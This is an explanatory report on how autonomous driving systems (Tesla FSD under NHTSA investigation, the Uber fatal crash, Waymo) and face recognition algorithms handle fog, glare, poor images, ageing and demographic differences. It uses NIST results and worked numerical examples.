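By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the findings of this first stage, PE24031. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

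Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, EA26002. In its second summary of the same title (2026), the agency raises the estimated number of vehicles from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, expresses concern about the updated software as well as the original, and adds six recent incidents for study. The larger figure is the estimated number of cars equipped with FSD, not the number known to have failed.

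The alleged defect is the failure to notice poor visibility and warn the driver in time. Some invented numbers show how early that warning has to come:

1. A car travels at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, in fog so thick that its cameras can detect a stationary vehicle only from 50 metres away.
2. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 27.8²/(2 × 7), or about 55 metres, so the car hits the vehicle even if it brakes at the moment of detection.
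3. A driver who needs two seconds to react travels another 56 metres before braking.

The system therefore has to recognise the fog while the road ahead still looks empty, and it cannot do this from a representation that is invariant to fog.

### Tesla's position and NHTSA's questions

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave for dropping radar. He claimed that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks are the only route to a general solution. In April 2025 Tesla added that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates degradation from glare.

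The name suggests that the network uses the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve detail in very bright areas that processing would lose, but they cannot recover detail lost when the sensor saturates or when fog scatters the light before it reaches the lens.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, puts 24 numbered requests to Tesla. Among other things, the agency wants:

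- a technical description of photon counting, the test results, and the hardware and software versions that use it;
- all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us";
- the distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the number of examples of fog, glare and dust used to train and test two versions of the degradation detector, with counts of correct warnings, false alarms and misses;
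- the reasons for a change in 2024 that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

NHTSA considers the document titled "Radar Saves Us" relevant to what Tesla understood about cameras' limits, but we can't tell from the title what the document concludes. The counts of false alarms and misses may be more informative. A more sensitive detector warns earlier in fog, but it also interrupts more drives in which the cameras are working well. The agency separately asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking in poor visibility led to more missed detections.

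It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether they match the system's real capabilities. In one, Tesla claims that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when snow or fog hides the road.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by about September 2027, and then closes the case or presses for a recall. The case appears to have still been open in late November 2026, with no sign of a recall.

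Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November, claiming "25x better handling of safety critical cases". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that Tesla had not defined a critical intervention or given the baseline for the improvement, so the claim is not evidence that the new version performs better in glare or fog.

### How an Uber test vehicle lost a pedestrian's path

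In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle carried lidar and radar as well as cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the vehicle's system had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The system classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

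Whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Suppose a woman is walking across a road at 1.4 metres per second and is 4 metres from the lane of a car that will arrive in three seconds. The software can calculate her speed from two positions recorded half a second apart and predict that she will be 4.2 metres further on, inside the lane, when the car arrives. It cannot calculate her speed from a single position, and if it then assumes that she is standing still, it predicts that the car will pass her safely.

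Uber's software alternated between predicting that Herzberg would stay where she was and that she would move along a neighbouring lane. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The software detected the danger only a little more than a second before impact, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

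A person pushing a bicycle combines two familiar things in an unusual way, so the unstable classification resembles laboratory failures on unseen combinations. But the wrong label need not have been fatal, because software that kept her past positions each time the label changed could have predicted that she would cross.

### Waymo's restricted driverless service

Waymo operates taxis without a human driver, using cameras, lidar and radar. It opens its service one city at a time, first driving there with trained staff behind the wheel, then usually carrying its own employees before it admits the public. It tests in snow and other difficult weather in the same gradual way. Each new city is a new domain, but Waymo can collect images from it and fix errors before it removes the driver.

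Waymo's safety research compares its vehicles' crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) counts crashes per mile driven without a human driver, separately for each crash type and severity. It estimates human crash rates in the same areas from police records and traffic volumes, corrected for unreported crashes. The study found substantially lower rates of injury crashes for Waymo, including crashes that injured pedestrians.

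Waymo employees carried out this research, but outsiders can check part of the data because the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA. The comparison is also much weaker for deaths than for injuries. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally safe fleet would average 0.57 fatal crashes over 56.7 million miles and would have a 57% chance of having none.

Waymo has also had to correct its software through recalls, the legal procedure for remedying safety defects. A May 2025 recall followed collisions with thin or unusual barriers such as chains and gates. A December 2025 recall concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses, although drivers must wait while children get on or off. Austin's school district had continued to report such cases after Waymo changed the software.

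### Failures of perception and failures of behaviour

Better OOD generalisation can prevent perception failures, in which the system's description of the scene is wrong or incomplete, but not behaviour failures, in which the description is adequate but the system takes the wrong action. The Tesla crashes in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead were perception failures. In the Uber crash, the sensors detected Herzberg, but unstable classification led to a wrong prediction of her path, and the planner acted on that prediction.

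The school-bus cases are harder to classify. One case prompted a federal investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a bus and then drove around it, so the car had evidently detected the bus. Waymo said the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position, though a careful human driver might still have waited.

In two other federal inquiries into Tesla, it is also hard to tell errors of perception from errors of decision. NHTSA began examining alleged traffic violations by FSD with its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), including FSD's ability to detect and respond to signals and signs. A car that runs a red light may have missed the light or misjudged what to do. In NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a petitioner alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The agency has opened a review but reached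 no finding. Any speeding could result from a misread sign, a failure to recognise that the limit is in force, or a bad decision.

An engineer could test whether perception or planning caused a mistake by replaying the recorded drive and giving the planning software a corrected description of the scene. If the software still makes the mistake, the fault is in the planning. This test is difficult with an end-to-end network such as Tesla's, which computes driving commands from camera images and may not produce a separate description to correct.

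### Are cameras enough?

In 2024 almost all other developers of autonomous vehicles combined cameras with radar and lidar, according to Fortune. Radio waves pass through fog that scatters visible light, so radar can measure the distance to a vehicle that the cameras can't see. Thick fog also scatters lidar's laser pulses, although Jalopnik claims that such conditions have little effect on lidar.

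Musk's claim that a second sensor can make the result worse is sometimes correct. Suppose a camera and a radar each estimate the distance to a car, with independent errors and no bias. The best average gives each sensor a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of its errors.

| Situation | Camera variance | Radar variance | Weights (camera, radar) | Variance of combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
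| Clear weather | 4 m² | 1 m² | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.80 m² |
| Fog, old weights | 100 m² | 1 m² | 0.20, 0.80 | 4.64 m² |
| Fog, corrected weights | 100 m² | 1 m² | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.99 m² |

With the right weights, the combined estimate is always at least as good as the better sensor alone. In fog with the old weights, it is worse than radar alone. Giving a poor radar reading too much weight in clear weather would likewise make it worse than the camera alone. Musk's argument shows that combining sensors badly can do harm, not that radar carries no useful information. A car with several sensors still needs degradation detection to determine how much weight to give each one.

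The comparison with human eyes has a similar weakness, because people can drive by sight in most conditions but also crash in fog and glare. A camera system that matched human vision would still have less information in fog than one with a working radar. The camera system would be cheaper and simpler, and could be safe enough if it reliably slowed or stopped when it could not see.

The crash record does not establish whether extra sensors make vehicles safer. The Tesla crashes fit the expected weakness of cameras, but nobody has tested the same software with and without radar on the same roads. The Uber crash shows that extra sensors do not help when the software misuses their data. Waymo has low injury rates, but it differs from Tesla in its maps, operating areas, software and testing as well as its sensors.

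### Restricting where a vehicle may drive

A developer can avoid some unfamiliar conditions by limiting where and when a car may drive. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. A car can enforce a geographic boundary by checking its position on a map, but to enforce a limit on fog it must measure the fog, which Tesla's degradation detection allegedly failed to do.

Tesla's Cybercab is a robotaxi that normally has no steering wheel or pedals. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that Tesla's guide for emergency services describes operation in moderate rain, fog or snow. Because there is no driver to take over, such a limit protects passengers only if the car can tell moderate fog from dense fog and stop safely when the fog thickens during a journey.

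### What crash figures leave out

Tesla publishes the distance driven per major collision. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, its October 2026 report for North America gives these figures over 12 months:

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver | 660,164 |

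FSD's safety advantage is about ninefold over the average driver but only threefold over other Teslas, so much of the larger figure may reflect the cars, their owners and the roads they use. Nobody has independently audited these figures. They also measure FSD with a driver supervising, so when the driver brakes in time for a pedestrian the cameras missed, the crash count does not include the failure.

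An average over all miles can also hide a severe weakness in rare conditions. Suppose one mile in 1,000 passes through dense fog and the crash rate there is 50 times as high as elsewhere. The fog then raises the overall crash rate by only about 5%. To detect the problem, an investigator would need to know both the number of crashes in fog and the number of miles driven in it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but that request does not cover visibility, so even a full answer would not give a crash rate for fog.

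Tesla and NHTSA also count crashes differently. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active in the last five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's visibility investigation uses 15 seconds. If a driver takes control eight seconds before impact, NHTSA counts the crash but Tesla does not. Federal reporting rules for driver-assistance systems use a 30-second window, according to IT之家's *特斯拉美国 Model Y 穿越高速隔离带致人死亡，驾驶辅助系统处于启用状态* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage.

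Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency also asks Tesla about numerous crash reports that the company filed several months or more after the crash.

A crash report may reveal little about the cause, even when it is filed on time. In August 2026 a Model Y crossed the central strip of a New Jersey highway and hit an oncoming car, killing its driver. Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system had been engaged but did not disclose which one. According to IT之家, it also withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's permitted operating conditions. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*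 (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in records with similar redactions. The system's being engaged does not prove that it caused the crash, and without the withheld details the public cannot tell whether the cameras, the planning software or the driver failed.

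## How well does face recognition cope with pose, light, ageing and poor images?

A face recogniser has to match photographs of the same person despite changes in angle, light, expression and age. On good photographs, the best algorithms now miss fewer than one person in a thousand, even when they search millions of faces. They still have trouble with very poor images, injuries and long gaps between photographs, especially if the first one shows a child. As well as causing misses, poor images can give two strangers similar representations, which leads to false matches.

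Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms from developers around the world. Grother (2026) reviewed NIST's results and the remaining problems in a June talk, *Face Recognition*.

### From photograph to decision

Software compares two photographs in four steps:

1. *Detection and alignment.* The software finds the face in each photograph, then usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. This removes differences in size and tilt before the network processes the image.
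2. *Embedding.* A network computes a vector of numbers from each aligned face. This is the representation that the software will compare.
3. *Similarity.* A formula turns the two embeddings into a score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. *Threshold.* The software declares a match if the score reaches a threshold T, which the system's owner chooses.

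Grother, Ngan and Watson point out in *NIST Symposium* that each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, which are not probabilities. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 NEC algorithm scored the pair 0.562, and a 2025 Paravision algorithm scored it 0.4118. Paravision's lower score indicated a stronger match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score that high with its algorithm, whereas about one in 500 reached the higher score with NEC's.

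### How the threshold trades one error for another

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. Suppose scores for different-person pairs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and scores for same-person pairs have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

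| Threshold | False matches per million pairs of strangers | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 180 | 0.02% |
| 0.30 | about 9 | 0.13% |
| 0.35 | about 0.3 | 0.6% |

Raising the match threshold makes false matches rarer but misses more common. An accuracy figure therefore means little without its operating point, the false match rate at which the tester measured it. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones.

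Searching for a face in a large collection requires a much lower FMR, because every stored face is another chance of a false match. At an FMR of one in a million, a search of 12 million faces would produce about 12 false matches on average. Testers report the share of searches for absent people that produce a false alarm, called the false positive identification rate (FPIR), and the share of searches for people in the collection that fail to find them, called the miss rate. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* reports that NIST compares algorithms at an FPIR of 0.003, or three false alarms in 1,000 searches. If comparisons were independent, this would require an FMR of about one in four billion for a collection of 12 million.

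### Why recognising faces is an invariance task

Developers train the network on photographs of a large number of people, with many photographs of each person. The person is the label, and pose, light, expression and age are nuisance factors. To identify the person in every photograph, the network has to map all photographs of the same person close together. Real photographs supply the changes in pose, light, expression and age that developers simulated in contrastive learning by altering images, as well as changes that are hard to simulate.

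A face recognition system usually has to recognise people who were not in its training data. After training, developers therefore discard the network's last layer, which names the people in the training set, and keep only the embedding. Embeddings of one person's photographs must form a tight cluster, far from other people's clusters, so that one threshold can also separate people the network has never processed. An embedding that falls just on the correct side of a boundary between two training classes does not meet this requirement.

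Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, proposed a loss that encourages this arrangement, and *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) describes it as widely applied. During training, each person y has a centre vector. The embeddings and centres all have the same length, so only their directions matter. For N images, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / (exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σⱼ exp(s·cos θⱼ))],

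where θ_y is the angle between image i and the centre of the correct person, θⱼ is the angle to the centre of another person j, s is a constant that scales the scores, and m is the margin. Without m, this would be an ordinary classification loss. The margin makes the image count as further from the correct centre than it is.

Suppose an image lies 40° from the correct centre and 60° from the only other one, and s = 10. Without a margin, the network gives the correct person a probability of 93%, so training has little left to correct. A margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, raises the first angle to 69° in the formula and lowers the probability to 20%. Training then continues to move the image towards its own centre and away from the other. If the other angle stayed at 60°, the image would have to come within about 31° of its own centre before the correct person's probability exceeded 50%.

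A fixed margin can do harm when a training image is so blurred that nobody could identify the face. The network can then reduce its loss only by using something else, such as clothing or the pattern of compression, which would be spurious features. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) therefore adjusts the margin to the quality of the image. It estimates quality from the length of the embedding before rescaling, because clear faces tend to produce longer vectors. If q runs from −1 for a poor image to 1 for a good one, the correct person's score becomes

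s·[cos(θ_y − mq) − m(1 + q)].

When q = −1, this is the ArcFace score. The value of q affects how strongly each image influences training, through the factor sin(θ_y − mq)/sin θ_y, where θ_y is the image's angle from the correct centre. With m = 0.4, the factor for a good image (q = 1) is about 0.25 at 30° and 0.85 at 80°, so training concentrates on the hard cases. For a poor image (q = −1), the factors are about 1.6 and 1.0, so an image far from its centre, which may be unrecognisable, gets relatively less weight.

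*MagFace* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) uses a margin that grows with the length of the embedding, and adds a term to the loss that rewards longer embeddings. Easily recognised faces end up with long embeddings and poor images with short ones, so a deployed system can also use the length to measure image quality.

### Falling error rates in NIST's tests

NIST keeps its test photographs secret, so developers cannot train on them. Its tests include far more people than academic benchmarks. The main collection in NIST (2019) contained 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

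Grother and colleagues chart the error rates of one developer, Rank One Computing, over time. At a false match rate of one in a million, its false non-match rate fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023. In searches of 1.6 million people, at a false alarm rate of 1%, its miss rate fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023. The charts do not show which photographs were used for either trend.

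The clearest series of results for the leading algorithms comes from searches of police mugshots of 12 million people. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that Idemia's algorithm found 99.88% of people in February 2023, a miss rate of 0.12%. CIOL's *NEC Face Recognition Ranks First in NIST Accuracy Testing* gives NEC's miss rate as 0.07% in March 2025. NEC (2026) announced a rate of 0.06% the following March, or about one miss in 1,700 searches. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed top results in a newer round of the same tests, so NEC may no longer lead. These are companies' accounts of NIST's measurements, and mugshots are favourable images because most people face the camera under controlled light.

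When error rates are this low, mistakes in the test data start to matter. Grother notes that the mugshot collection contains some people recorded under two identities, as well as twins and siblings. If the software correctly matches two records of one person, the test may count this as a false alarm. Keeping the false alarm rate at its target then requires a higher threshold, which causes more misses. Part of the remaining error may therefore come from the records rather than the algorithms.

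Not every algorithm is this accurate. NIST's one-to-one test, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, has more than 350 entries. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the entry in 112th place in 2026 had an FNMR of 1.08% on pairs of border photographs, at an FMR of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* gives FNMRs of 0.25% to 0.35% for the best entries in 2020. Those were measured at an FMR of one in a million for visa photographs and one in 100,000 for mugshots. The image sets differ, but a mid-ranking algorithm bought in 2026 might perform worse than a leading algorithm from 2020.

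Grother also warns against keeping an old algorithm in service. Embeddings from two different networks are not comparable, so to replace the algorithm, the owner has to keep the original photographs and compute a new embedding for every person in the collection.

### The capture envelope

Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the collection, the stored photograph is not too old or manipulated, and the new image lies within the capture envelope. This envelope is the range of image conditions in which a recogniser is expected to work. It covers pose, light, expression, resolution, blur, compression, distortion, closed eyes and anything that hides part of the face. The pose limits are narrow, at 5 degrees of turning left or right (yaw), 5 degrees of nodding (pitch) and 8 degrees of sideways tilt (roll).

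Face recognition can work beyond these limits. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a collection of portraits of 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs of himself. Algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when the search photograph showed him in full profile or with his head pitched by 40 or 55 degrees. They also found it from photographs with sunglasses or a shadow on his face. In the hardest cases, the portrait came first with only a weak score, or just one algorithm found it, in 15th place, or it did not appear among the first 50 candidates. These searches used a few chosen photographs of one man, so they show what is possible but do not give an error rate.

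In a larger test, several algorithms ranked the correct person first in about 95% of searches that matched frontal and profile photographs among 1.6 million people, according to a presentation by the developer ROC (2024), formerly Rank One Computing. Police take profile mugshots under controlled conditions, but a street camera may add blur and poor light to the same angle.

A profile photograph hides half the face, and the network cannot compute that half from the image, so the embedding has to rely on features visible in both profile and frontal views.

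Poor lighting can also remove information before the network receives the image. Many cameras record only 256 levels of brightness. If a camera sets its exposure for a bright window behind a person, the face may occupy only a few of the darkest levels, and its details disappear. Grother and colleagues show an underexposed photograph that fails to match and a better exposed one of the same person that matches. Underexposure affects people with dark skin more often, which is one source of the differences in accuracy between groups. Some newer cameras detect the face and adjust the exposure to it.

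A system can avoid some of these errors by checking each image as it is taken. Grother and colleagues compare two kinds of camera station. One accepts every picture, so it never fails to capture an image, but it produces more misses later. The other detects the face and rejects poor pictures, so it sometimes needs another attempt but has a lower false non-match rate (FNMR). A published FNMR can therefore look better because the system has already rejected the difficult images. Retaking the picture works at a passport gate but not with a street camera, because passers-by will not pose again.

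### Ageing, especially in children

Unlike poor light, ageing changes the face itself. NIST measured its effect using photographs of 1.6 million people arriving at the US border. It ran 3.8 million searches, balanced by sex, age group and the number of years between the person's two photographs.

Grother reports that an algorithm Clearview AI submitted in February 2024 missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when the stored photograph showed a young teenager and the new one was taken ten years later. It was most accurate for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. Men were easier to recognise than women at most ages, but not in the teenage years. Grother adds that some algorithms were much better than others, so these figures do not apply to all of them.

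A person's age in the first photograph seems to matter more than a few extra years between photographs. With a 2023 Panasonic algorithm, misses rose only slowly as the gap grew from 10 to 15 years, but they were higher for teenagers at every gap. A face changes quickly between 13 and 23, and the network has to map both faces close together while still separating the teenager from a brother or sister. Training collections probably contain few people photographed at both ages. An agency can reduce the problem without a better network by replacing children's photographs more often.

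Grother lists injury as another remaining source of error, along with very poor images. An injury can change a face suddenly and in ways that few training photographs show.

### How poor images make strangers look alike

Grother shows that a poor image can produce false matches as well as misses. In his example, a comparison involving a face of just 32 by 24 pixels gave two different people a high similarity score. Turning the head further to the side also raised both the FNMR and the FMR at the same threshold.

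A likely explanation is that the network must produce a vector even when the image contains little information about the person. If that vector depends mostly on the blur or the angle, blurred or profile images of two strangers will have similar embeddings. The embedding is then neither sufficient to identify the person nor invariant to blur or angle. Many recognisers also compare only the directions of the vectors and ignore their length, which might have indicated that the image was poor.

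A small shift in scores can do a lot of damage. In the invented example from earlier, suppose poor images raise the average score for strangers from 0 to 0.1 and lower the average for the same person from 0.6 to 0.45, while the spreads stay the same.

| Images and threshold | False matches per million pairs of strangers | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Good images, threshold 0.30 | about 9 | 0.13% |
| Poor images, threshold 0.30 | about 2,100 | 6.7% |
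| Poor images, threshold 0.40 | about 9 | 31% |

A threshold chosen on good photographs may not give the same false match rate (FMR) on poor ones. In this case, the system's owner would get over 200 times as many false matches as the original test suggested. Raising the threshold would restore the old FMR, but the system would then miss almost a third of same-person pairs.

Grother advises keeping such images out of the network. A quality check before the comparison or a minimum face size can do this. Where distant cameras make small faces unavoidable, researchers are combining the face with body shape and the way a person walks. *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026) summarises this work on long-range recognition.

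### Face masks as a natural experiment

Millions of people began wearing masks within months during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. This tested how existing face recognition algorithms handled a nuisance factor that was rare in their training data. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) lists two NIST reports on recognising masked faces, one from July 2020 on pre-pandemic algorithms and one from January 2022 on later ones.

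For the first report, NIST digitally added masks to existing photographs. The person, pose and light stayed the same, so only the mask could explain any increase in errors. Misses rose sharply, even for algorithms that made very few errors on uncovered faces. After developers adapted their algorithms to masks, many of the new versions missed far fewer masked people.

This recovery means that the upper part of the face contains enough information to identify most people, and that the older networks had not learned to rely on it when the rest was hidden. The later algorithms may also have benefited from other improvements, since accuracy on ordinary photographs was rising at the same time. To isolate the effect of training on masked faces, a developer would have to train the same network with and without them.

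Training cannot restore the information that a mask hides. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and that using it with a mask increases this risk.

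## Why do face recognition errors differ between groups of people, and between tests and the street?

Missed matches depend mostly on photo quality, so a group has more of them when cameras photograph it badly. False match rates differ between groups by much larger factors than missed match rates do, even on good portraits. Recent tests of UK police systems show how much these differences depend on the threshold, and how much worse a system can perform in a street trial than in a test on recorded images.

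### Two errors with different causes

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that tracks differences between groups, attributes many false non-matches to poor photography. It lists overexposure of fair-skinned faces as well as the underexposure of dark-skinned faces mentioned earlier. If nobody adjusts the camera for height, it photographs very tall people from below and very short people from above. Better lighting and camera placement can reduce these errors without changing the algorithm.

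A face recognition algorithm makes more false matches in one group than in another when it gives pairs of strangers in that group higher similarity scores. Almost every system applies the same threshold to everybody, so more of those pairs cross it. In the invented example from the previous section, scores for pairs of strangers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and a threshold of 0.30 gave about 9 false matches per million pairs. If the mean for a second group is 0.04, the same threshold gives about 100 false matches per million. The shift is less than one standard deviation, but it multiplies the false matches by about eleven because the threshold is far out in the tail of the distribution.

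NIST names limited training data as one possible cause of the displacement. Ordinary training weights errors by how often they occur, so features that distinguish East Asian faces from one another do little to reduce the total error of a network trained mostly on European faces. If the network learns those features poorly, its embeddings of different East Asian people will lie closer together.

### What NIST found in 2019

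*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On good application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

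Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This supports the idea that training data helps explain why error rates differ between groups, since Chinese developers probably had more East Asian photographs to train on, but the study did not compare the training sets.

The false negative results fit the image-quality explanation. On US mugshots, taken with equipment standardised to photograph all races well, African American and white people had the lowest false negative rates. On lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others.

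These algorithms are now old, and even in 2019 not every algorithm showed the differences. Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate search algorithms. They therefore advise system owners to test their particular algorithm on the images it will process.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classification, although people often cite it as evidence about face recognition. It found that commercial programs misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. A gender classifier assigns one photograph to a category it learned in training, whereas a recogniser compares two embeddings. Both may suffer from unbalanced data, but the error rate for one cannot be used to estimate the error rate for the other.

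### How list size multiplies false alarms

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) of a search grows with N, the number of people on the list. If the comparisons are independent, it is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

The formula follows because a search produces no false alarm only if none of its N comparisons does. The table compares two groups, one with an FMR of one in a million and the other with an FMR ten times higher.

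| People on the list | FPIR, lower-FMR group | FPIR, higher-FMR group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |

The ratio between the two groups' false alarm rates stays near ten while both rates are low, but more people are affected as the list grows. At 100,000 entries, most searches for someone from the second group who is not on the list produce a false alarm.

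The table's figures are calculated as if everyone on the list were equally likely to cause a false match. But most false matches involve people of similar sex, age and ancestry, so the error rates also depend on who is on the list. Suppose false matches occur only within a group. If 9,000 of the 10,000 people on a list belong to the first group and 1,000 to the second, the FPIRs are 0.9% and 1.0%. If each group supplies half the list, they are 0.5% and 4.9%. Over-representing a group on a police list can therefore increase that group's false alarms, even if the algorithm has the same false match rate within every group.

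NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples from its current table of search results. One algorithm's false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, the FPIR for West African women was about 19 times as high, while a third kept the FPIR within three times the rate for Eastern European women. Some algorithms therefore still show large differences between groups, but an agency can choose one with much smaller differences.

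The factors of 200 and 19 reflect both the algorithm's errors and the make-up of NIST's list, which contained 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 Eastern European and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur only within these groups and the rates are low, the larger number of East Asian women than Eastern European women explains a factor of about 3.4, which leaves a ratio of about 60 in the underlying FMR. The list had fewer West African women than Eastern European women, so the same correction raises their ratio from 19 to about 50. These estimates are rough because NIST warns that some search algorithms do more than compare the face with each entry in turn, and the formula does not hold for those algorithms.

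### Does balanced training data help?

If having too little training data from a group shifts that group's scores, the obvious remedy is to collect equal numbers of faces from every group. *Racial Faces in the Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2019) provides a test set divided into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. The same researchers later released a training set with equal numbers of people from the four groups.

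Other researchers have found that balanced training data does not ensure equal accuracy. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained on seven proportions of men and women. The accuracy gap remained when the data was balanced, and was smallest when the training set contained more men than women. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam and colleagues, 2021) reported less bias after training only on African faces than after training on a balanced set. Some groups may need more training images than others, and the proportions needed may differ between networks.

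Wu and Bowyer (2023) point out in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* that giving each group equal numbers of people and images does not balance head pose, brightness or image quality. If one group's photographs are darker, the effect of the lighting on test results will look like a difference between the groups themselves.

The standard test in Racial Faces in the Wild is also too small to measure the false matches that matter in a police search. It uses about 6,000 pairs of photos per group, and half of those pairs show two different people. NIST sets its thresholds for comparing groups at an overall false match rate of 0.00003. At that rate, 3,000 pairs of different people would produce an average of 0.09 false matches, so a tenfold difference between groups could easily go unnoticed.

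### Can a network ignore sex and ancestry?

Another approach removes information about the group from the embedding, often by applying the adversarial training described earlier to groups of people instead of domains. In *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation*, Gong, Liu and Jain (2020) trained a network to separate identity from sex, age and race, and reported smaller differences in accuracy between groups.

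This is harder than removing the effect of light. In Achille and Soatto's theory, a nuisance factor is independent of the label, but a person's identity largely determines their sex and ancestry. An embedding that identifies everybody on a list must also distinguish the men from the women, so it can't be both sufficient for identity and fully invariant to the group. Gong and colleagues propose a way to recombine the demographic and identity features to make the representation more robust.

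Partial removal can still help if every embedding in a group contains the same extra vector. That vector raises the cosine similarity between different people in the group, and subtracting it lowers their scores. But if the scores are high because the network never learned the features that distinguish people in the group, subtraction cannot add those features.

### Would separate thresholds solve the problem?

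A system's owner can instead keep the network unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. The table continues the invented example and assumes that both groups have the same distribution of same-person scores.

| Threshold | False matches per million, first group | False matches per million, second group | Misses in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 9 | about 100 | 0.13% |
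| 0.34 | about 0.6 | about 9 | 0.47% |

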